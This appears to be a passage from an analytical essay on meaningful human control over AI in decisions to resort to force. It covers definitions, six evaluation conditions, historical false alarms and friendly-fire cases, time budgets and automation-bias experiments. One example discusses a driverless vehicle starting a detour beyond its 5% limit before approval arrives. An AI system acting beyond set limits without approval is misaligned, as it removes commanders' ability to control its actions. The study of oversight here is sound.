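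This argument is persuasive about what control requires, but it doesn't show how often people using such software fail to meet that requirement.

### Approval, oversight and responsibility

Nominal approval is a sign-off that does not depend on the merits of the proposal. A minister who would sign any order gives nominal approval, even if every order happens to be sound. A careful minister whose staff sent only sound orders would have identical records, so an evaluator has to find out what the minister would do with a bad order.

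Oversight means watching or reviewing. A parliamentary committee that learns of a strike a month later oversees the armed forces, but it had no control over that strike. An officer who watches a system in real time has control only if they can stop it before the damage occurs.

A person can be responsible for an outcome without having control at the critical moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car properly but is responsible for the crash because of the earlier choice to drink. A leader who authorises automatic retaliation in advance could be responsible for a war in the same way. Organisations can also blame people who never had control. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a self-driving car that suddenly hands over to its driver in a difficult situation, and the driver is then blamed for a design fault. Kozlovski discusses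 the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, and argues that naming the safety driver as responsible would not be enough to satisfy tracing, because the person named must also have suitable training and a technical means of acting.

### Control or command

Some researchers on military technology want to replace "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers machines that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody can stay attentive. She draws a comparison with advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander could similarly write an "advance control directive" for a system after long practice with it in simulations.

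Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base their version on mission command, in which many Western armies tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. They argue that direct control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Armies already have doctrine for holding people accountable when they delegate. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has also moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control" and now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

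Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital under fire. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message does not get through, so the vehicle starts the detour before receiving approval, which arrives when it is partway round.

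Hepworth and colleagues present this as command working well, and for an ambulance it may be. But the commander's approval played no part in the decision to leave the route. If the vehicle had been carrying missiles towards a border, the approval would have come after the machine exceeded its limit.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight and intervention, which is much narrower than the accounts above. Van Diggelen and colleagues already count limits that people set in advance as control. Article 36 treats control as a way of achieving a commander's intent. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) cites Miller's legal argument that meaningful human control is whatever control commanders need to meet their obligations under the law of war. On either of these last two views, a commander without control can give orders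 but cannot ensure that people or machines follow them.

Command still describes some situations better. Nobody can supervise a submarine drone that is out of radio contact, so its owners must rely on the limits they set before it left. Devitt herself warns that advance care directives often fail to produce the intended outcome because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody foresaw. International crises are at least as unpredictable. Mission command also assumes someone has already settled the goal, but in a resort-to-force decision the leader is still deciding whether to fight.

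### A torpedo and a reflexive operator

Two cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, a crew fires a guided torpedo, which steers itself to the target. Van Diggelen and colleagues count this as human control because people made the moral decision before launch. They are less sure about a naval mine that waits for the sound of a certain kind of ship, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The second case, from Article 36, involves shells already in service that search an area chosen by a commander and strike the first object with the right heat signature. That object is meant to be an armoured vehicle but could be a tractor or a school bus. People leave more of the decision open, and usually for longer, as the examples move from the torpedo to the unmanned vessel.

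Standing permission for software to retaliate against a cyberattack is much closer to the unmanned vessel than to the torpedo. As with the torpedo, people decide beforehand and a machine carries out the decision. But a torpedo runs for minutes towards a ship the crew has already picked out, while the permission could remain in force for months and apply to an attacker nobody has yet identified.

The other case is an operator who has a full file on each target, ten minutes to read it and the power to refuse, but approves every strike by reflex without opening the file. Article 36's original button-presser, by contrast, had no information, and every definition above rules out that case.

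| Account | Torpedo fired at an identified warship | Operator who could judge but never does |
|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled, if the crew understood the weapon and would have spared a hospital ship | Not controlled, unless the software itself responds to the right human reasons |
| van Diggelen and colleagues | Controlled, because people decided before launch | Unclear: the operator is able to decide, but in effect the machine does |
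| Boardman and Butcher | Controlled, if the crew's choice was informed | Controlled, read literally, because the operator has the ability to choose |
| US directive | Acceptable, if the crew could exercise appropriate judgement | The design passes, though the operator breaches a separate duty of care |
| Article 36 | Controlled, if the area is small and the time short | Not controlled, because nobody reasons about the attack |

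This operator tends to satisfy definitions based on ability. The rule that Amoroso and colleagues propose has the same weakness, since someone can be "in a position to" judge without judging. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would object to the operator only if the software failed to track the relevant reasons. If it tracked them perfectly and its designers satisfied tracing, the operator would be redundant. But nobody can establish by testing that software tracks the reasons for going to war, so an evaluator has to consider whether the operator is actually judging.

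### Six conditions an evaluator can check

Each of the six conditions listed below draws on at least one of these sources, but no source sets out all six.

| Condition | What to check | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can the person notice a problem, think and act before the step becomes irreversible? | Article 36; van Diggelen and colleagues; Boardman and Butcher |
| Information | Does the person know the goal and the circumstances, and have evidence besides the machine's own output? | Article 36; Amoroso and colleagues |
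| Understanding | Does the person know what the system can do and where it fails, and accept responsibility for using it? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven; Kozlovski |
| Willingness to judge | Does the person weigh the merits of each case? | Article 36 |
| Authority | Can the person refuse, change or stop the action, in practice as well as on paper? | Amoroso and colleagues |
| Effect on the outcome | Does a different human decision lead to a different result? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven; Boardman and Butcher |

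Time and information are the requirements with the broadest support. Van Diggelen and colleagues also have limited experimental evidence from eight soldiers who worked with simulated robot dogs in virtual reality. The soldiers felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Some also said that keeping control should not require them to approve many of the robot's actions, so an evaluator shouldn't treat more approvals as more control.

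Willingness to judge has the narrowest support, resting mainly on a position on weapons from the campaign group Article 36, which demands "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". It belongs on the list because without it the operator who never opens the file would meet the requirements for control. Renic's notion of control is broader and includes whether people keep reasoning morally about force at all.

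An operator's authority to overrule the machine depends partly on incentives. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. An evaluator should therefore read the rules and also find out what happened to the last operator who overruled the machine.

The list leaves out accountability, which Article 36 includes among the elements of meaningful human control, because holding someone to account after the event can't change the outcome. Accountability matters here mainly because people who expect to answer for a decision may examine it more carefully.

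A person has to meet all six conditions, because more of one cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, an extra hour does not help an analyst nobody will listen to. The sources give no numerical thresholds, so evaluators must set their own for each step, preferably before they see any results.

The conditions will usually fail at different points in the chain. A head of government has ample authority, and their refusal normally settles the matter, but they are unlikely to understand how the software reached its forecast. The analyst who does understand may have no power to stop anything. Control over the whole decision then depends on whether the analyst's doubts reach the leader in time and whether the leader is willing to listen.

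## What it means for control to be lost at a point

Renic's proposal is a single short recommendation, which he has published twice under the heading "Test for moral and political suffocation points". Suffocation points are his term for the points in the decision chain at which people can no longer exercise meaningful human control. In Erskine's policy report of August 2025, he suggests virtual reality exercises as one way to find them. In his article of January 2026, he keeps most of the wording but drops virtual reality, and adds that researchers need to study human control over the decision to resort to force in its own right.

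He uses "suffocation" to describe what he expects AI to do to moral and political judgement in general. In another recommendation he asks governments to keep some slack in the process, so that people have room to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. A suffocation point is presumably where that room runs out, though he doesn't define it further. He is more explicit about control, which he takes to include "the inclination to ethically reason and the capacity to ethically intervene".

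Renic offers no test for either half. Since nobody can observe an inclination directly, an evaluator can instead look at what people do when the facts change.

### A definition that can be tested

People have lost control at a step in the chain, under stated conditions, if at least one of these is true:

- **Practical loss:** a change in the responsible people's well-founded judgement would not change the outcome.
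- **Ethical loss:** the responsible people could object, but good reasons to object no longer lead them to do so.

"Responsible people" are the people the procedure gives the decision to. A well-founded judgement rests on evidence, so a lucky guess doesn't count, but the judgement may still be wrong. The outcome has to be something the step can affect. For a watch officer that is the warning that goes to superiors, and for a head of government it is whether the forces attack. The conditions include the pace of events, people's workload and who is on duty.

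A good reason to stop an attack will stop it only if three links hold:

1. The reason reaches the responsible person while there is still time.
2. The person acts on it.
3. The person's action changes the outcome.

Practical loss is a break in the first or third link, and ethical loss is a break in the second. If each link holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have held, the reason stops the attack only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An evaluator who measured only one link would report 80%. The evaluator also needs matching cases with no reason to object, because an officer who rejected every missile warning would catch all the false ones but be no more responsive to the evidence than one who accepted every warning.

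Either kind of loss can occur alone. Suppose an air defence officer realises that an approaching aircraft is an airliner and orders a halt after the missile has left its launcher. The officer's moral judgement is sound, but it comes too late to affect the outcome. An operator who approves every strike without opening the file has time to stop each one but exercises no moral judgement. Ten more minutes might have saved the airliner, but they would not help this operator's targets, because the file would still go unread.

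Ethical and practical loss of control can be hard to tell apart from outside. Staff who have learned that their objections never change anything may stop objecting, which looks like ethical loss but has a practical cause. Renic warns that operators may become "morally and politically inert actioning devices", and he partly blames opaque systems that leave too little time. Evaluators should therefore check whether objections can change decisions before concluding that people no longer care to object.

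### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes it indicated five. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at an early-warning centre, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had caused the false alarm. The two countries were not at war, so this case concerns the resort to force, specifically nuclear force.

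Petrov was far from certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) reports that he relied partly on ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites and which had not confirmed a launch. Radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm. He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that he was also suspicious because the alert was so strong and had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. Under the protocol, he was supposed to base his decision on the computer readouts alone.

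All three links held at Petrov's desk. He had reasons for doubt, he acted on them, and he changed what his superiors heard. But he did not reason about the morality of nuclear war. He said he had no time to think about starting a world war and "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was". On a strict reading of Renic's phrase, he might fail for lack of ethical reasoning. He passes the counterfactual test, because evidence that an attack is not happening is a good reason to object to retaliation, whatever the officer is thinking. This makes the test easier to run, but an officer who objects only to protect a career would also pass.

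It is less clear that he prevented a war. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, said that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack before retaliating. If so, there would have been no nuclear strike whatever Petrov had decided, and under a literal reading of the definition he had no control. That reading is wrong because a backup doesn't make the first safeguard useless, just as a second working brake on a car doesn't make the first one useless. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by examining each step as if all later checks would fail. Petrov himself thought they would have failed, and told the BBC that nobody above him would have disputed a report of an attack.

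Petrov also believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm. He said they were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, while he was the only officer on the team with a civilian education. Nobody can check this, but if he was right, humans had control at that desk on some shifts and not on others, even though the software and rules were the same. Testing only Petrov would not have shown how other officers would act at the same desk, so a test of the post needs many different occupants.

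### The timetables of 1914

Leaders could lose control to a procedure long before computers existed. Germany's army expected to fight both France and Russia, and planned to defeat France first. Stein (2021) explains in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* that in 1913 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, cancelled the alternative plan for a large deployment in the east. After that, Germany effectively could not fight Russia without fighting France first. Political leaders had explicitly approved the army's planning.

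On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II received a mistaken report that Britain would guarantee French neutrality, and he told Moltke to march the whole army east. According to HistoryNet, a popular history site, Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". The general who had run the railway department was outraged when he learned of this after the war, and in 1925 he published a book to show that he could have moved four armies east in ten days.

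Historians may never settle which of them was right. HistoryNet also says that the army had a careful plan for an eastern attack, which is hard to reconcile with Stein's account of the plan's cancellation. Either way, the Kaiser had lost control in practice. If Moltke was right, the Kaiser had lacked the means to change the deployment since 1913. If the railway general was right, the Kaiser had the means but did not know it, because Moltke, without asking the railway department, had told him the change was impossible. Better advice on the day would have helped only in the second case.

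Austria-Hungary's planners had worked out their point in advance. Their chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, repeatedly said that he had to know by the fifth day of mobilisation whether Russia would enter the war. Until then, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, the army could stop or reroute its trains without losing much time. But when Russia began to mobilise, the railway office turned out to need 24 hours to process the change, which shows that a planned deadline is only an estimate until someone tries to meet it.

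These examples concern which enemy to fight more than whether to fight at all. The popular historian Barbara Tuchman made the larger claim that heads of state tried to back away from war but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg remarks that such claims appeal to people because they excuse political leaders. He largely accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a diplomatic process that might have led to a settlement. But Russian leaders had knowingly taken risky military steps on 24 and 25 July, and the danger of war had made governments interested in negotiating.

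Tuchman's description fits Austria-Hungary's ministers even less well. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, they met on 7 July and discussed the risk that an attack on Serbia would lead to war with Russia, and all but the Hungarian prime minister favoured demands so harsh that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them. No timetable constrained them at that stage, so they had control but used it badly. To show that leaders have lost control, an evaluator needs evidence that a well-founded objection would have failed, not just that a leader felt swept along.

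### A response authorised in advance

Suppose a leader with full information and good advice orders software to retaliate immediately against a certain kind of cyberattack, and six months later it does. The leader had control when giving the order. If nobody could have stopped the retaliation when it came, people had lost control at the execution step.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay about military operations in general, would probably be more lenient. They consider people meaningfully involved if those people can understand, challenge and override a system's outputs, either at the point of decision or "through upstream design authority". Their view has some merit, because every irreversible act has a moment after which nobody can stop it. A soldier cannot recall a bullet, but not every shot is a worrying loss of control.

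Control depends on how much could change between the last chance to intervene and the harm. Little can change in the second or so that a bullet is in flight, but in six months the other state could change its government, or a third state could learn to route its attacks through the other's computers. Even if the leader has full information in January, the leader cannot know then what will happen by June. The leader could reduce the problem by letting the permission expire after two days unless renewed, or by keeping a tested off switch.

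Whether a government should accept the remaining loss is a separate question, and the contributors to Erskine's report differ on it. Davis would prohibit the automation of resort-to-force decisions. Deeks wants senior leaders to give clear instructions about whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and under what standards.

### If control erodes gradually

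One could object to looking for points at all, on the grounds that people lose control gradually and never at a particular moment. In the first part of their essay, Annett and Giordano describe how this might happen. The software takes over more of the filtering and ranking, people have less time to reflect, and they question the software less as it keeps performing well. They still have formal authority, but it becomes difficult to say how much of the decision is theirs. Annett and Giordano give no measurements, though the account is plausible.

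Human control can weaken gradually and still have a cut-off, just as the law sets an alcohol limit for drivers even though alcohol impairs them by degrees. *Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2021) notes that people have mainly used that phrase for a threshold of control they consider necessary. An evaluator could set a threshold by deciding, before an exercise begins, that analysts must catch at least 90% of serious errors. Suppose they then catch 96% when they receive 10 reports an hour, 91% at 20 and 70% at 40. By that standard, control is lost somewhere between 20 and 40 reports an hour, and further exercises could narrow the range. Choosing 90% over 88% is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing the threshold beforehand prevents anyone from relaxing it after a disappointing result.

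A point where control is lost is a step in the chain under a particular set of conditions, so it can move when the conditions change. If an analyst needs four minutes to check a report, one analyst can check 15 an hour and two can check 30. Two analysts can therefore keep up with 25 reports an hour. If one goes home sick, the other will fall behind, even though the software and procedures have not changed. A diagram that marks a single step in the chain would not show this. Annett and Giordano take a similar approach in the second part of their essay, where they propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds of escalation.

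The objection still partly holds over longer periods. Analysts who have worked with a reliable system for a year may check it less than they did when evaluators tested them, and the evaluators may also have grown used to lower standards. The evaluators would need to repeat the test and judge the results by the threshold they originally wrote down.

### When the loss is upstream

A leader may carefully study three military options and reject two, without knowing that the software dropped the option of waiting before anyone saw the list. An evaluator who examined only the final approval would find nothing wrong, because the leader responded sensibly to the options presented. Annett and Giordano write that decision-support systems in intelligence and surveillance narrow the choices people perceive before any human review begins, though they cite no figures and are discussing military operations.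 *Principles into Practice*, teaching materials on military ethics, warns that claims about human involvement can mislead unless people say which loop they mean.

This is a good objection to testing only the signature. The definition still works if evaluators start with reasons that exist in the world, whether or not they are in the leader's folder. They can pick a good reason to hold back, find the earliest step at which somebody could have noticed it, and follow it towards the final order until it disappears. For the missing option, the loss might trace back to the engineers who decided what kinds of plan the software would generate.

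A reason can be lost at one step and recovered at a later one. When a chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026, the check at the analyst's desk failed, but the chain as a whole narrowly held. A failed step becomes a point of lost control for the whole chain when nobody after it can and will correct the error.

### Control and blame

Losing control is different from a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held to account. The case of the leader who authorised the cyber response shows that people can lose control without leaving such a gap. A gap can also arise when people had control. If ten officials could each have stopped an attack, but each reasonably relied on the other nine to check it, it would be hard to say whom to blame. Erskine worries about leaders who come to believe that software has taken over part of their responsibility, and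 wants governments to state explicitly that it has not.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person whom others wrongly hold responsible for something he or she had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) bases its argument on high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them, and war is not its subject. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

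If a watch officer needed thirty seconds to reject a false alarm but had only eight, an evaluator who reported that the officer "failed to exercise judgement" would mistake a practical loss of control for an ethical one and put the fault in the wrong place. To avoid this, evaluators should record which of the three links broke and what the person could have done at the time.

Petrov had control and used it well, so he was not a moral crumple zone, but his superiors treated him somewhat like one. The BBC reports that they reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook. According to the Los Angeles Times, they probably gave him no reward because a reward would have drawn attention to the satellites' failure.

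## How speed and volume remove the chance to intervene

A sound objection is useless if it comes too late. To check whether people could have objected in time, an evaluator adds up four intervals and compares the total with the time left before the action becomes irreversible:

notice + judge + communicate + stop < time left

Timing starts when the first evidence of a mistake becomes available anywhere in the system. *Noticing* lasts until a responsible person sees that evidence, and *judging* lasts until that person decides whether it is good enough to act on. *Communicating* lasts until the decision reaches whoever can halt the action, and *stopping* lasts until the people or machines carrying out the action halt. The *time left* ends at the last moment when a halt would still prevent the harm. For a missile that nobody can recall, that moment is the launch.

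A crew can meet this time budget on average and still sometimes be too late. If the four steps take four minutes on average and five are available, the crew may still need more than five minutes one time in five.

### Nuclear warning

American satellites detect a missile launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half as long. If the president wants to launch America's land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, the launch must be complete within that time. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, puts the launch process at two minutes, which leaves at most 28 minutes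 to detect the attack, check it, brief the president and decide.

Estimates of the president's share vary widely:

- Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reckoned on three to seven minutes in 1979, according to a memoir quoted in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012).
- Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say less than ten.
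- One NTI page gives twelve at most, while NTI's timeline of a launch leaves two or three at best.

The differences come mainly from assumptions about how long the earlier steps take. Neither the president nor anyone else can cancel the order once it has gone out.

The best-documented false alarm, described in Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), shows how people can meet such a deadline. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The duty controller told bomber crews to start their engines, while staff called NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, which had no sign of a launch. A faulty circuit in NORAD's communications equipment was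 randomly replacing zeros with twos in messages reporting the number of missiles.

Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were false. The satellites and radars that fed the posts directly showed no launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The staff could judge the data quickly because they had a second source that did not pass through the faulty equipment. Stopping the response took longer, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

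Seven months earlier, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training exercise into a working NORAD computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after six minutes, satellites had not confirmed an attack and leaders decided not to retaliate. This account is hard to reconcile with a National Security Archive headline that says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

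None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch, and in the June 1980 case the staff met the time budget. The president's time to judge is the weakest part of the process, because it is whatever time the earlier steps leave. Chambers, Warden and colleagues are less worried in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019). They point out that staff recognised every past false missile warning before it reached a presidential decision, and that the president can always wait. American submarines on patrol would survive an attack, so the pressure to launch land-based missiles quickly would be strong only if a massive strike on American forces seemed likely to succeed.

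The deadline is partly a matter of policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal to let presidents order a delayed response, called "decide under attack". Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option of a prompt launch, mainly because it deters attack. But a government prepared to absorb the first strike no longer has to decide within 30 minutes, which could give its leader far more time than faster software would.

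When these warnings come in peacetime, they bear directly on the decision to resort to force. But Chambers and colleagues think a mistake is more likely during a war, when leaders would be deciding whether to escalate.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The United States and Iran were not formally at war, but the ship was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, so the case falls between resorting to force and fighting a war. No head of government took part in the decision.

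The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed events from the ship's recordings. Radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, just after it left an airfield that Iran's air force also used. It flew towards the ship and did not answer warnings. The crew also received a brief identification signal that matched Iranian F-14 fighters, though the signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground.

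Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew about the aircraft for roughly four of those minutes, while he was also fighting the gunboats with a jammed gun, and he had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. In the last half minute, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude.

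Lack of time only partly explains why judging failed. Even this crew could have spared the few seconds needed to read the altitude. The captain's large screens could not display altitude in real time, so he relied on others to report it. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last false report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the matter. Both defended the captain's decision, though they were reviewing the conduct of their own forces.

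Crowe also explained that the long-range radar in the ship's Aegis combat system normally gives a crew more time, but not when an aircraft takes off nearby. This one approached at about six miles a minute, and the captain believed he had to decide by the time it was about ten miles away. The crew detected it at 47 miles, which gave them roughly six minutes. Detection at 100 miles would have given them 15, and faster processing could not have made up the difference.

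### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, on 22 March 2003, a crew in Kuwait saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The object was a British Tornado descending towards its base. The crew sent an electronic query to identify it but got no reply, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

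According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the battery's crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying a missile were too broad and that the army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system. It also found that the battery could reach headquarters only through another battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

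On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Its public summary does not state how much time the crew had to respond. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft, which suggests a weakness in their judgment.

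The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Software that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have raised about as many false alarms as true ones. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two of eleven engagements. The board recommended giving operators more control. The batteries intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles under the existing procedure, so that change could weaken the defense against a heavier attack.

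The Tornado posed no threat, and the American crew faced a one-minute deadline only because the software had misidentified the aircraft as a missile. They could not know that, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real. False nuclear warnings create the same problem on a larger scale, because people have to find the error before the deadline it created.

### Too many cases per reviewer

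People can also run out of time when no single case is urgent:

time per case = reviewers × working time ÷ cases

Ten analysts who each spend six hours a day reviewing reports have 3,600 minutes in total. If 120 reports arrive each day, the team can spend 30 minutes on each one. If new software raises the number to 1,200, the team has three minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the team can properly check 360 reports a day, and the other 840 get little or no review. One source reported that reviews of targets in Gaza took 20 seconds each. At that rate, the same ten people could approve 10,800 cases a day.

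This average leaves out waiting time. Reports arrive in bursts, and an analyst cannot use idle time in a quiet period to check reports that arrive later. In a standard queueing model, a single analyst receives reports at random and takes a varying amount of time to check each one. The average time from a report's arrival to the end of its check is then the average checking time divided by (1 − load), where load is the share of the analyst's working time that the reports require. The table assumes an average checking time of four minutes.

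| Reports per hour | Load | Average time until the check is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 13.5 | 90% | 40 minutes |
| 14.25 | 95% | 80 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 12 to 13.5 reports an hour adds an eighth to the work but doubles the delay. An analyst can clear a backlog only in spare time, which at 95% load is three minutes an hour. If a warning must be answered within 30 minutes, one analyst can meet that deadline on average at 80% load but not at 90%. Two analysts sharing a queue at 90% load would take about 21 minutes on average. The formula describes a steady flow over a long period, so a short crisis may end before delays become this long. But reports in a crisis probably bunch together more than the formula assumes, which would lengthen delays.

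Reviewers can also avoid the queue by shortening each check. The delay then disappears from the records, along with much of the judging.

When leaders decide whether to resort to force, volume is mostly a problem for the staff below them. According to Hart and Goldwater, American warning staff held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms went to a more senior conference, and none reached the one that would have included the president. This filtering protects the president's time only if the staff have enough time to do it. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said the complacency about handling such false alerts disturbed him.

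### When both sides automate

The time left to intervene can also depend on how quickly an opponent reacts. Suppose two states' forces respond to each other in turn, and the fourth response is irreversible. If officers on both sides take five minutes over each response, the fourth comes after 20 minutes. If one state installs a system that responds in five seconds, the fourth comes after about ten minutes. If both do, it comes after 20 seconds. Someone who needs two minutes to notice, judge, communicate and stop can intervene in the first two cases but not in the third.

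If one side responds slowly, both sides have more time to decide. A state that automates its defences therefore leaves less time for its opponent as well as for its own officers. It may still want to automate, for fear that the other side will strike while its officers are thinking. The opponent then has the same reason to automate, even if both would prefer the slower arrangement.

The numbers here are invented, and no known war has started this way. Deeks's underwater vehicles would follow the same pattern, however. The danger also depends on what the systems do. Software that blocks a cyberattack by closing a network connection gives the other side little to respond to, whereas software that attacks the intruder's computers makes another response more likely.

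### Whether AI buys time

In principle, AI in early warning could give leaders more time to think. Chambers and colleagues write that the earlier a government identifies a threat, the more time it has to develop options and consult advisers. They recommend improving pre-launch warning and suggest better tools for presenting information to the president.

Leaders gain time only if the software saves more time than people spend checking its output. If it cuts analysis from six minutes to one, the leader gains two minutes when the check takes three but loses two when it takes seven. Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to expect long checks: no one can tell from a good average record whether a particular alarm is one of the rare mistakes, machine-learning systems make errors that no person would make, and their reasoning is opaque. They give no measured checking times.

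Their argument is strongest when people can check only the software itself. In June 1980 the staff did not need to understand the faulty circuit, because they could see the sensor data directly. According to a National Security Archive document about a false alarm, direct sensor data also let officials spot anomalies within 60 seconds. AI could plausibly save time in a system that keeps such independent sources. If every screen displays the output of the same model, people will have to either spend longer checking it or trust it.

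The people deliberating must also get the time that is saved. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent time pressure, such as a missile's flight time, from pressure that superiors create by demanding more decisions. When the pressure is inherent, a minute saved in analysis can be spent on judgement, but when superiors set the pace, they can use that minute to demand another target or an earlier strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The witnesses were discussing targeting, and their warning is weaker evidence than a measurement.

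Most decisions to start a war are made without an incoming missile setting the deadline. Austria-Hungary's ministers discussed attacking Serbia three weeks before they declared war. In such cases, faster analysis matters less than whether leaders use the time they already have, and a forecast that the chance to strike will end on Friday could make them use less of it. An evaluator can check how the time saved on analysis is used by recording how long people spend judging before and after the software is introduced. If analysis takes five minutes less but nobody spends longer on the decision, the saved time has been used to act sooner.

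## How AI advice weakens human judgement

Saving time helps only if people use that time to exercise judgement. A leader may have a week to decide and full authority to refuse, and still approve whatever the software recommends. That would be an ethical loss of control, because good reasons to object would no longer lead the leader to object. Researchers have suggested several ways machine advice could cause this. They have studied one of these, automation bias, in experiments with thousands of people, but the support for the others is mainly argument and historical examples. None of the experiments described here involved real leaders deciding whether to start a war.

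### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

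People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants who got every practice question right also changed fewer of their answers after AI advice (18%) than those who got none right (more than 25%).

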